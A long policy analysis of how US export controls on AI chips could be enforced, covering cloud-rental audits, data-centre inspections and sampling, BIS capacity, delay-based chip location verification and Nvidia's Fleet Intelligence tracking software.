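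Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits as "relatively invasive" and suggest limiting them to heavy users in places with a high risk of prohibited use. The audits seem slightly more invasive than that rating suggests. A customer's logs can show when it is training a large model, how big the project is and when it stops, and competitors would pay for that information. European or Indian companies may object to a cloud provider sending it to the US government, especially if their own rules on confidentiality forbid it. An independent auditor could reduce the problem by examining the logs on site and giving BIS only the names of restricted customers that exceeded the limit.

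Another weakness is that the cloud company collects, calculates and adds up the figures itself, so an auditor has to compare them with something outside the company's control, such as the electricity supplier's bills. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as medium.

Even an honest provider knows only what customers rent from it. A company could rent 700 H100s from each of four unrelated providers. Each would supply 11.1 million TPP without exceeding the threshold, but the company would have 2,800 H100s in total. The rule on linked data centres helps only if the sites work together. Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose that cloud companies share information, as American banks do to detect fraud. Sharing would also help when one group rents through several subsidiaries, which a provider might otherwise record as separate customers.

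A tenant that splits its use across unrelated data centres will find it harder to train one large model, because the chips exchange data constantly during training and links between such centres are much slower than those inside one. Work such as answering users' questions or running many small experiments is much easier to divide. The lack of shared records is therefore a bigger weakness for limiting a company's total computing power than for preventing a single frontier training run.

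### How much Chinese companies rent

Trade figures can't show who rents a chip, but they do allow a rough upper limit on how much computing capacity Chinese companies rent outside the United States and China. Epoch AI places 72% of the capacity added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves about 18% for all other countries combined. That 18% includes whatever Chinese companies rent there, along with everything that everyone else there uses. If Chinese companies rented a third of it, they would have another 6% of the world's capacity, equal to more than half the capacity inside China. The third is only an illustration, and the true share could be much lower.

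Individual deals can be large. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, had bought 32 racks containing about 2,300 Blackwell chips for use by the Shanghai start-up INF Tech. The 32 racks total about 83 million TPP, based on National Law Review's figure of 2,592,000 TPP a rack, which is nearly seven times the new threshold. A dozen deals of this size would equal about 63,000 H100s by TPP.

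BIS should soon have better information than outsiders do. Licence applications from existing data centres and reports on recommender systems will describe restricted tenants. But they won't cover tenants below the threshold or those renting in the United States, and operators that ignore the rule won't apply for licences.

### Malaysia and the cloud companies

Malaysia had already tightened its own rules on physical shipments in July 2025, when its trade ministry began to require a permit, with at least 30 days' notice, for exporting or transshipping American AI chips. This should make it harder to move a server from Johor to Shenzhen, but an operator that rents out a server in Johor does not need the permit, because the chips stay in Malaysia. To check rentals, Malaysia needs information about tenants. It has reason to be careful about demanding this information, because Chinese customers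 bring business to its data centres, but it also has reason to cooperate with the US, because BIS considers a country's export controls when it decides on licences for chips going there.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises cloud companies that they may have to amend contracts to require customers to disclose their owners and, in some cases, their own customers. Cloud companies also need a documented method for measuring the TPP available to restricted companies. An operator with a few large customers could track this by hand, but one with thousands of customers and constantly changing allocations would need software that warns it before a new contract crosses the threshold.

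Some companies may volunteer more information to keep their access to American chips. In February 2026, G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company, announced a framework meant to make the use of its computing power more transparent. The framework was still under development when Avellar and Grunewald described it. Its value to BIS will depend on whether someone other than G42 can check the records.

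## Inspecting the data centre

Companies in the supply chain write almost all the records described so far, and a dishonest company can forge its own. An inspection lets an outsider look at the hardware. In the Johor example, the paperwork listed 40 servers at the data centre, but the truck's load from Singapore was too light by the weight of ten servers. A visit should show whether all 40 are there.

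### The visit, step by step

Avellar and Grunewald set out an inspection procedure for BIS or an independent auditor. Before the visit, the data centre sends its declared inventory with serial numbers and a map of which racks hold which servers. It also sends any export licence, its end-use statement, its shipping and receiving logs, and the names and credentials of the staff who will meet the inspectors.

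The declared inventory isn't enough on its own. If the Johor operator had sold ten servers, it could leave them off the list, and inspectors would still find everything on the list in the building. They need a second list from someone else, such as the server maker's build record. BIS's own files are only a partial substitute, because they record what sellers have shipped over the years, not what a site holds now. Inspectors can sometimes see that something is wrong without checking serial numbers against a list, for example if a company has bought 2,000 servers and its only building has room for 200.

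On arrival, the inspectors check the staff's credentials against the names they received and count the servers. They then draw a random sample, read the serial numbers on the hardware and compare them with both lists and the data centre's equipment database. They should reveal the sample only once inside, since an operator that knew it in advance would only need to have those machines ready.

A matching label doesn't prove that a machine is genuine. Inspectors have been deceived before, and US prosecutors allege that this happened in a case involving Supermicro servers. Inspectors should therefore check the labels for tampering and confirm that the equipment works. The best proof is attestation, in which a running chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it. This takes longer than reading a label, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening by serial number and using attestation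 to confirm. Attestation doesn't work on a server still in its box, so inspectors would have to power up a few boxed servers or come back later.

The inspectors photograph the equipment, recording the time and place in each image, and save copies of the inventory records. Their report gives the serial numbers they checked, any discrepancies, the operator's explanations and a recommendation on what to do next. BIS can consult it when the company's licence comes up for renewal.

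### How many chips to check

Inspectors can't examine every chip at a large site, but they don't have to. The arithmetic is the same as for tracing servers through the paperwork. If a share p of the chips is missing, the chance that all n chips in a random sample are there is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5%, for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Share missing | Chips to ask for | Chips missing from a site of 20,000 |
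|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 200 |

The number of chips an inspector needs to check hardly depends on the size of the site, unless the sample is a large part of it. Detecting a 5% loss takes a sample of 59 chips whether the site has 20,000 chips or 200,000. If all 59 are there, the inspector can be fairly confident that less than 5% of the site's chips are missing, but several hundred could still be missing at the smaller site.

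The formula assumes a complete list, a random draw and reliable identification. Chips that aren't on the list can't enter the sample. The draw isn't random if staff steer the inspectors towards one hall, or if the inspectors read 59 numbers from the nearest rack. As with document checks, drawing 59 servers is safer than drawing 59 GPUs. The sample has to be larger if the inspectors might not recognise a substitute.

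A missing serial number can also have an innocent explanation. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where about 0.45% of the chips needed replacing each year. If a site replaces chips at that rate and its list is a year out of date, a sample of 299 has a 74% chance of including at least one chip that has broken and been replaced. Inspectors therefore need the repair records before they draw conclusions from a single mismatch.

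Sampling works poorly for very small losses. To have a 95% chance of noticing that eight chips, one server's worth, are missing from a site of 100,000, inspectors would have to check about 31,000. Inspections are therefore much better at detecting the loss of a training cluster than the loss of the handful of chips that a military laboratory might want.

### Who has a right to enter

BIS calls its visits end-use checks. Some take place before it decides on a licence application, but nearly all are post-shipment verifications, in which an officer confirms that the goods are where they should be and that the buyer is using them as declared. BIS specialists choose the shipments, and an export control officer, usually based at a US embassy or consulate, makes the visit. BIS normally notifies the foreign government or the company before a visit.

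American officials have no general right to enter a private building in another country, so they need the company's consent and often the host government's cooperation. BIS can make access a condition of a licence. If an official can't complete the check, BIS rates the check "unverified". BIS should then put the company on an internal watch list, which brings closer scrutiny of future licence applications, and may add it to the public Unverified List, which makes trade with it harder.

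BIS has not always followed through on its checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) counted 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. BIS had rated 38 unfavourable, meaning there were signs of a violation, and 94 unverified. The auditors reviewed all 132 and 25 of the favourable ones. Only eight of the 94 unverified checks led to an addition to the Unverified List. One company in Hong Kong didn't answer BIS's request and had no premises there. The officer handling the check recommended listing it, but nobody nominated it for the list.

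BIS replied that almost 20% of the Russia and Belarus checks did not have a favourable result, which it took as proof that the checks work. They did identify suspicious buyers, but in most of the cases without a favourable result, the officer could not establish what had happened to the goods. Companies also have little reason to agree to a visit if they can refuse one and stay off the list.

Nvidia is a private company, so it can inspect a customer's site after shipment only if a contract allows it or the customer agrees. It may have no contract with a company that bought its servers through a distributor and a reseller. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would keep carrying out these checks, according to the Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*. Its engineers presumably know the hardware better than an embassy officer does,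 and it can stop supplying a customer that refuses. But Nvidia also profits from further sales, and outsiders usually cannot verify what it reports finding, as with its visits to Megaspeed.

### How many visits BIS can make

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after shipment, and export control officers carried out about 88% of the total. These checks cover everything BIS controls, including aircraft parts and machine tools as well as chips.

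In 2022 and 2023 BIS had 11 of these officers abroad and completed about 1,500 checks a year, so each officer handled roughly 120 a year if their share of the checks was the same then. Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, reports that a single officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. That area includes four of the five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026 for their risk of diversion. Grunewald thinks BIS makes very few routine checks on AI chips.

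His paper also estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, provided that inspectors visited larger sites more often. About 18% of the computing capacity added since 2022 is outside the United States and China. If the 20 million chips shipped by late 2025 are spread in the same way, 3.6 million are in those countries. Inspecting them at this rate would take about 3,000 visits a year, over 60% more than the number of checks BIS made on all goods in 2025. These visits would occupy about 25 officers full time, even if a data centre took no longer to inspect than an average site.

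BIS also has trouble keeping track of the checks it has ordered. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that BIS selected 642 exports to China and Hong Kong for post-shipment verification between fiscal years 2020 and 2024. Ninety-nine of these cases were still open months or years later, and in 23 of them nobody had made the visit. BIS's managers learned this from the auditors. Their case system sends no reminders, so supervisors have to look through the checks one at a time.

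According to the same audit, BIS verified about 0.01% of exports to China and Hong Kong in 2024. This figure makes enforcement look weaker than it is, because it counts all exports, including goods such as soybeans that don't need inspection. BIS pointed out in response to the audit on Russia that most American exports are outside its jurisdiction. The share of controlled chips that an officer has seen would be a much better measure, but BIS doesn't publish it.

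Funding may increase. The $450 million request for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, would add 40 export control officers abroad and 290 enforcement agents in the United States, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* (2026). Forty officers could make the 3,000 visits with some time to spare, but only if they did little else.

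The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary* would give BIS the full amount, 91.5% more than in fiscal 2026. The committee approved the bill in May by 32 votes to 28. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, released in November, would give BIS $414.2 million. Neither bill is law, and a stopgap act keeps BIS spending at roughly the 2026 level, about $235 million a year, until 11 December. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) explains that Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, may prefer another short extension so they can shape the final bills.

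It is also unclear whether 40 is the right number of officers. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that BIS hadn't assessed how many staff it needs in the long term. BIS also rejected the Inspector General's recommendation that it work out how many high-risk shipments to check, arguing that a target would encourage officers to rush.

### Video checks and returned chips

Inspectors can avoid much of the travel by checking chips remotely or having the owner send some of them in. Avellar and Grunewald compare three such methods with an in-person visit. The effectiveness ratings below are theirs.

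| Method | Cost to the inspector | Burden on the data centre | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit in person | High, mostly travel and staff time | Outsiders enter the data hall | High |
| Fixed cameras | Equipment at the start, then low | Installation, then a permanent view of the hall | Medium |
| Walkthrough directed by the auditor | Low | Staff time and a temporary view of the hall | Medium |
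| Random return of a chip | Low per chip, once BIS has a registry and places to receive chips | A chip is out of service for some days | High |

Fixed cameras have a precedent in arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) watches nuclear material with cameras in tamper-evident housings, and United Nations inspectors in Iraq used remote-controlled cameras to monitor missile-engine test stands. In a data centre, each camera would carry a digital certificate proving which device produced the footage, and would be in view of at least one other camera.

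Cameras can show when a server leaves the building, whereas an annual visit would only find it missing later. But they can't read the serial number of a GPU inside a closed server, so they are better for counting machines than for identifying chips. Avellar and Grunewald consider cameras intrusive only during installation, but a cloud company's customers might disagree, since a government or its auditor would be watching the hall all year.

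In a walkthrough, an employee carries a camera around the data centre while the auditor gives directions over a live link. The auditor might ask to see a particular rack, have a server opened or have the employee hold up a code. These unpredictable requests are meant to expose recorded or computer-generated video, which Avellar and Grunewald regard as a serious threat to any remote check. Signed timestamps and location data make a fake harder to produce but don't rule it out. A walkthrough is cheap enough to use often and suits following up on a minor discrepancy. It works poorly when the auditor already suspects the operator of fraud, because the operator's own staff are holding the camera.

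All of these checks can miss hardware at an undeclared site. In the 1980s the IAEA concentrated on the facilities Iraq had declared, which contributed to its failure to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme. Chip inspectors have an advantage if they have the manufacturer's list, because a chip in a secret building would be missing from where it was supposed to be.

Random returns would let officials check chips outside the data centre. BIS would pick serial numbers from a central registry, and the owner of each selected chip would have 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check that it was the right chip and send it back. If the chip arrived late, showed signs of tampering or never arrived, BIS would investigate or send an inspector.

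The deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. It is weaker evidence in Southeast Asia than elsewhere, because air freight from China can arrive well within two days. Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose that owners use an established carrier such as FedEx or DHL, whose records show where it collected the package. In this region, those records are probably better evidence than the deadline.

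One argument is that returning chips would add little to the work of replacing broken ones. This holds for a programme that samples a whole market, but not for a test aimed at one site. At a replacement rate of 0.45% a year, owners of a million chips replace about 4,500, so returning another 299 would add about 7%. A data centre with 2,000 GPUs replaces about nine a year, so returning 59 would add more than six times that number. The 0.45% rate is also rough, since it amounts to only about five chips a year out of 1,056.

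The study covered A100s and H100s, and newer hardware may be harder to take apart. In Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, the chips sit four to a liquid-cooled tray, and an operator may have to pull out a whole tray to send in one chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest BIS could reduce the disruption by lending replacements from a reserve stock. The plan depends on the registry, which doesn't exist yet. BIS would also have to give embassies secure storage and train staff to spot fakes, so Avellar and Grunewald propose starting in a few places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

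### Private auditors

BIS could also leave most of the inspections to private companies. Under Grunewald's proposal, an importer of AI chips would have to hire an export auditor that BIS had accredited. The auditor might be an accounting firm, a testing company such as SGS or Bureau Veritas, or a new specialist. It would visit sites at random, following a plan that BIS had approved, and report any evidence of diversion to BIS. BIS could make hiring an auditor a condition of the export licence, or exempt importers who hired one from needing a licence. Either way, importers who wanted the chips would have to let the auditor in, which would solve much of the access problem.

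The proposal would need far fewer officials than direct inspection. Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that BIS could set up the scheme with three people in two to five months and run it with six to 14. Inspections at the rate he recommends would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005% of their purchase price. That works out at roughly $3,000 a visit, which seems low for sending a skilled inspector to a data centre, possibly abroad. But even at $30,000 a visit, inspections would cost only 0.05% of the chips' price, so the case for auditors doesn't depend on the estimate being accurate.

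The more serious problem is that the importer chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that often finds missing chips may lose customers to one that rarely does. In a study of a global clothing brand's working-conditions audits, Palmarozzo (2023), *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, found that the brand's in-house auditors recorded more violations than outside auditors did. Clothing factories are not data centres, and in-house auditors may differ from outside ones in ways other than who employs them, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a hired firm will be as strict as a BIS officer.

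Grunewald responds that BIS would control accreditation and could penalise auditors that didn't carry out their approved plans. A large testing company that broke its plan to please one client would risk its whole export-audit business. This should deter auditors from skipping visits, because BIS can ask for the photographs and serial numbers. It seems less likely to deter them from inspecting carelessly, since BIS would find out only if someone inspected the site again.

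BIS could deal with some of this by assigning auditors to importers at random and paying the auditors from a common fund, so that no importer could choose a lenient one. It could also repeat a small share of the inspections itself. Repeating 5% of 3,000 visits a year would mean 150, only slightly more than one export control officer handles now.

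## Verifying location from the chip's response time

An inspection shows that a chip was in a data centre on the day of the visit. Delay-based verification could check the chip's location every day without anyone travelling. A computer at a known place sends the chip a message over the internet and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby.

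Brass and Aarne proposed the method for AI chips in 2024, in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank. The basic idea is older. Companies already use timed messages to check which country their data is in, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*.

### One exchange between a landmark and a chip

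The computer that does the timing is a landmark server. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe the exchange, which goes roughly like this:

1. The chip opens an encrypted connection to the landmark.
2. The landmark sends a challenge, which is a long random number that it has never used before, and starts its clock.
3. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
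4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.
5. The landmark converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without a signature, a quick answer to the landmark could have come from any cheap machine in the right city. Each challenge has to be new, or the owner could record a correct answer and send it again later.

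The landmark does all the timing, so the chip doesn't need an accurate clock. But the time the chip spends signing counts as travel time. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the distance limit, so signing has to be fast.

Most GPUs can't manage an internet connection by themselves, so an unsigned design note with the same title as the IAPS paper proposes that the server's CPU relay the messages. The CPU must never be able to copy the key.

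### The key that H100s already have

Nvidia's H100 and later data centre chips already support attestation, in which a chip proves its identity cryptographically. Nvidia built it for confidential computing, in which a customer processes secret data on somebody else's server. The customer first wants proof that the GPU is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. The GPU provides this proof by signing a report on its firmware and settings.

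Intel (2026) lists the H100 and the B200 among the chips that its attestation service can check. Nvidia's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* explains how to check all the H100s in a server together with the switches that connect them. These checks don't show where the server is, but they do mean that millions of chips already contain a suitable key.

James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, believes the remaining work is modest. He told AI Frontiers (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2025) that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the key is on the chip itself, where it is hard to remove. He said Nvidia would need only a firmware update to let the chip communicate with landmarks. Estimates of the time needed range from as little as six months, an IAPS figure cited in Transformer's *Chip location verification is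 the new export control battleground*, to two to four years in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The estimates may not cover the same work, since a firmware update is only one part of a working system.

### From milliseconds to kilometres

Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or 200 km per millisecond. If a round trip takes t milliseconds, the signal covers at most 200t km in total. The chip can be at most half that distance away:

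maximum distance in km = 100 × t

Suppose a data centre near a landmark in Johor Bahru claims to have a particular B200. If the chip is there, it might respond in a millisecond or two. If it is in Shenzhen, about 2,590 km away in a straight line, it can't respond over fibre in less than about 26 milliseconds, however good the connection.

| Round trip to Johor Bahru | Greatest distance | What the reply shows |
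|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | The chip is in or near southern Malaysia, possibly in Singapore |
| 5 ms | 500 km | It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Jakarta |
| 19 ms | 1,900 km | It is not in mainland China or Hainan |
| 26 ms | 2,600 km | It could be in Shenzhen |
| 200 ms | 20,000 km | It could be anywhere on Earth |

The landmark's operator can rule out China without knowing where a missing chip is. Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is about 1,970 km from Johor Bahru, so a reply within 19 milliseconds means the chip is not in China, except possibly on some small islands in the South China Sea. A data centre that has its chips in Johor should pass this test easily.

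The test is much harder near a border. IAPS gives the example of Gdańsk in Poland and the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, which are about 100 km apart. A chip in Gdańsk would have to respond to a local landmark within one millisecond to show that it was not in Kaliningrad.

A stricter version of the test uses the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which nothing can exceed. The maximum distance for a response time of t milliseconds is then 150t km. IAPS expects that chips that are where their owners say they are would often fail to prove it under this version, perhaps more than half the time. The change would matter little in Johor, where the time limit for ruling out China would fall from 19 milliseconds to 13, but in Gdańsk the time limit would fall to two-thirds of a millisecond.

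### Why a slow reply proves nothing by itself

Real replies nearly always take longer than the formula's minimum because data waits in queues, passes through many routers and rarely travels in a straight line. IAPS describes a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km to cover a distance of 7,500 km. It also found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart. At 356 milliseconds, the formula gives a limit of 35,600 km, so it can't rule out any location on Earth.

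IAPS used measured internet delays to estimate the response times a regulator would see from a landmark in Osaka. A chip in Tokyo would answer in about 9.3 milliseconds, which puts it within 933 km of the landmark and rules out China. A chip in Shanghai would take about 48.5 milliseconds, which puts it within 4,848 km, a range that includes both Shanghai and Tokyo. The chip could be in either city, so its owner hasn't yet shown that it is in Japan.

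O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could assume the worst about a chip whose location is unproven. This makes sense for enforcement, since otherwise anyone could avoid the check by answering slowly, but it penalizes honest owners with poor connections. The test described in the design note would reduce this problem by sending about 20 messages and using only the fastest reply, because congestion can only slow a reply. The test would also be repeated over hours or days before a chip was flagged.

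Some precaution of this kind is essential. If about 3.6 million AI chips are outside the United States and China, and 0.1% of them fail the location check by chance on a given day, the regulator would have 3,600 unexplained results. Many would come from the same few data centres with network trouble, which would make them easier to explain, but 3,600 is still a lot for an agency that completed 1,840 end-use checks in a year.

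A chip's past response times can also help show whether it has moved. If a chip has responded in one millisecond for six months and then starts taking 30, someone should ask the owner why, though the cause may only be a change of internet provider.

Even a fast reply is not conclusive, because a determined adversary may be able to defeat the timing.

### Using several landmarks

Each landmark's response time places the chip within a circle around that landmark, so with two landmarks the chip must be where the circles overlap. For example, Kuala Lumpur is about 290 km from Johor Bahru. If a chip responds to a landmark in Johor Bahru in 2 milliseconds and to one in Kuala Lumpur in 1.5, it is within 200 km of the first city and 150 km of the second, so it must be at least 140 km from Johor Bahru. If the owner claims to keep the chip in Johor Bahru, the response time from Kuala Lumpur shows that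 the claim is false, which the Johor Bahru measurement alone would not.

Calibrating the landmarks can also make the circles smaller. Landmarks measure delays between one another, and because the true distances are known, these measurements show how far messages usually travel in a given time in that region. The design note would set the limit so that about 95% of the measurements fall within it. This gives a better estimate of where the chip is, but without the certainty of the physical limit.

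A landmark inside or beside the data centre would be more precise still. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, described such a device in a 2025 talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*. A trusted module near the GPUs would send each one a challenge, and the GPU would have to return a signed reply in under 10 microseconds. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply in that time would show that the GPU was within 1.5 km. Signing so quickly would probably require purpose-built circuitry, and somebody would have to ensure that the module wasn't moved.

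### The H100 prototype and other tests

Developers have demonstrated a prototype on H100s. According to Transformer, it used the chips' attestation feature, and servers on Google Cloud Run, an ordinary commercial service, timed the replies. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary. Neither account gives a measured accuracy. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for a bill to require location checks, also mentions H100 prototypes, but its precision figure of about 50 miles (80 km) describes the method in general. The prototype therefore shows that an H100 can take part in the exchange, but not how precisely landmarks can locate it. Nvidia has since built software that estimates location from delays, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025).

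Alpay and Alpay (2026) provide better figures in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They rented GPUs and tested whether the machines were where the providers claimed. They mostly used RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices around the world, and checked the timings against the true site and a set of false ones.

| Machine | Landmarks used | Location result | False sites |
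|---|---|---|---|
| Server in Sofia | 30 | Smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km | Rejected nine but accepted Reykjavik |
| Server with a V100 | 167 | Within 270 km of the claimed site | Rejected all 11 |
| Server with a B200 | 168 | Within 44 km of the claimed site | Rejected all 11 |

A nearby landmark seems to matter more than a large number of them. For the B200, the nearest landmark received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, so the server was within 79 km of it. The V100 had almost as many landmarks, but the nearest reliable one could only place it within 298 km. In Sofia, even the fastest reply took about 32 milliseconds. If a landmark in Johor received a reply that slow, the chip could still be in China.

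The B200 test began with 169 landmarks. Alpay and Alpay discarded one because it reported a reply time that was physically impossible for its registered position. An enforcement system would need landmarks with verified locations.

These tests measured the network connection to the server, and the GPU did not sign the replies. They are good evidence that timing can locate a data centre to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, but not that a particular B200 was inside it. A signature from the GPU would add that evidence.

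The B200 result is in line with earlier research on ordinary computers. The design note cites a 2022 study that located machines in Europe to within 100 km using 80 landmarks. Sheng and colleagues' *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) achieved similar precision over much of the area tested, mainly in the United States, where it used 450 landmarks. Southeast Asia has different networks, so the method may not be as precise there. But even an error of several hundred kilometres would be small compared with the distance from Johor to China.

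### What the landmarks would cost

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million and that running the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, assuming 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each a year. The 2024 IAPS paper gave a lower estimate of less than $1 million to set up and run the whole system for several years, with several dozen landmarks at most. It must have assumed much cheaper servers as well as fewer of them, because even 36 landmarks at $25,000 each would cost $900,000 a year.

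Even the higher figure, $12.5 million a year, comes to only about $3.50 per chip across 3.6 million chips, or 0.01% of the H100's release price. At Grunewald's estimate of $2.5 million per million chips, random inspections of the same hardware would cost a similar amount, $9 million a year, but inspectors would see only a sample, while landmarks could test every connected chip daily. Neither figure includes the cost of investigating chips that fail a check. Data centre operators would also need to adjust their firewalls, which normally block unexpected messages from outside.

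Finding enough servers shouldn't be difficult. IPinfo, a company that maps internet addresses, reports in *The Infrastructure Behind Active Measurement* that it operates more than 1,300 servers in over 550 cities. It finds servers easy to rent in London and much harder to rent in places such as Monrovia, but landmarks for AI chips would mostly go in cities that already have large data centres. IAPS would place only a few landmarks in each region far from China and Russia, and roughly one per major city in East Asia and parts of Southeast Asia.

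The abolished AI Diffusion Rule required companies seeking national authorisation for their data centres to be able to show that chips had stayed in the approved country. BIS named delay-based verification as one possible way to do so, according to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*.

### Satellite positioning and internet addresses

Satellite positioning is usually accurate to within 3 to 100 metres, compared with 10 to 1,000 km for timed replies, according to IAPS. But the signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and ordinary GPS receivers can't tell whether a signal is genuine. Researchers from the University of Texas showed this by using fake signals to steer a yacht off course without its instruments detecting it. Enforcing export rules also rarely requires knowing which street a chip is in, so most of the extra precision would be wasted.

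Galileo, the European satellite system, has a service that authenticates its signals. O'Gara and colleagues think this could supplement internet timing near sensitive borders, where a difference of 50 km matters. The data centre would have to install an antenna, and might also need a secure clock near the chip.

Internet addresses are easier to check, since commercial databases already match them to places. However, an address identifies a network connection, not a chip. Users can also disguise it easily, as *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads*, an expired IETF proposal for an internet standard, points out. Address records can still reveal contradictions, for example if a chip appears to be in Johor but its traffic arrives through a provider that doesn't operate there.

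### Chips that don't answer

A chip can respond only if it has power and a network connection and its owner allows the exchange. Anyone who diverts servers while they are still in their boxes will never connect them to a landmark. Some secure data centres have no internet connection, so they would need another kind of check.

The method can narrow the search for smuggled chips, but it can't find them. Chips in permitted places respond, and the regulator can ask about the rest. The regulator needs a registry of chips to know which ones didn't respond.

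Suppose 240 of the 320 GPUs in the Johor example answer in a millisecond or two, and the other 80, from ten of the 40 servers, don't answer. Those chips might be in China, in a storeroom or behind a broken switch, but an inspector would know which serial numbers to ask for and wouldn't need to draw a random sample.

Avellar and Grunewald rate only one of their ten methods, delay-based verification, as both highly effective and not invasive. The effectiveness rating seems fair for chips that are in use and connected, but it is generous for chips in transit or storage, which can't respond.

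The check also depends on the chip's key staying secret. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract the key. They propose instead to identify each GPU by small physical differences between chips, and they re-identified up to 100% of the GPUs in small tests. Alpay and Alpay also told two GPUs apart every time, but theirs were different models, and an inspector would need to tell one B200 from another. Their full timing sweep of a B200 took about 2.5 seconds, long enough for light in fibre to go round the Earth 12 times. A test that slow could help identify the chip, but somebody would still have to measure its distance separately.

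The landmarks need protection too. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift the estimated location by about 700 km. That isn't far enough to make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Johor, but it could move one across many other borders. Sheng and colleagues designed their system to tolerate false measurements from some landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald would have the chip makers run the landmarks, since they know the hardware best, but BIS would then be relying on a seller's measurements of its own customers' chips.

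Nor does a correct reply give any information about who is using the chip, so the method can't detect a remote tenant in Shanghai.

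## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and other chip makers' tracking

Data centre operators install Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software mainly to find faulty, overheating or idle GPUs, but it also reports each GPU's serial number and location. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use it.

### From an optional service to a requirement

Nvidia was still developing the service when it announced it in December 2025. Customers could choose whether to install the software, which would read data from GPUs but could not change how they worked. According to TechInformed, Reuters reported at the time that the software would estimate a chip's location from how long messages took to reach Nvidia's servers, starting with Blackwell chips. In its own statement, Nvidia mentioned only "health, integrity, and inventory", and Tom's Hardware noted that the company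 had not formally confirmed the location function.

Nvidia had a commercial reason to be careful. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company over suspected tracking and remote shutdown functions in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and repeated the denial when it announced the new service.

News reports give different dates for the launch of Fleet Intelligence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* gives 2025, while Converge Digest (2026) reported its introduction in May 2026. Nvidia announced the service in 2025. It made the service generally available, free of charge, on 11 May 2026 (Nvidia, 2026), although a few cloud companies had tested it earlier.

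Cloud companies first came under pressure to join Fleet Intelligence in early November 2026, when those in Southeast Asia had to enrol if they wanted to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to Bloomberg reporting in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, so a growing company would find it hard to refuse. The announcement on 30 November extended the requirement to all non-US neoclouds. Nvidia described the software as a way for customers to verify "the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", as quoted by Mint.

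### What the software collects

The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server and enrols it with a code from Nvidia's website. The agent reads the GPUs' temperature, power use, workload and errors, and sends the data to an online service. Nvidia (2026) publishes the agent's code, so customers can check what it collects. The agent can also save its results to local files. This would suit a data centre with no internet connection, but Nvidia's service would then have no record of the results.

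An inventory report is the most useful output for tracking chips. Nvidia's *Get inventory report* lists what the report contains, and some of those items are harder to falsify than others.

| Entry in the report | Where it comes from |
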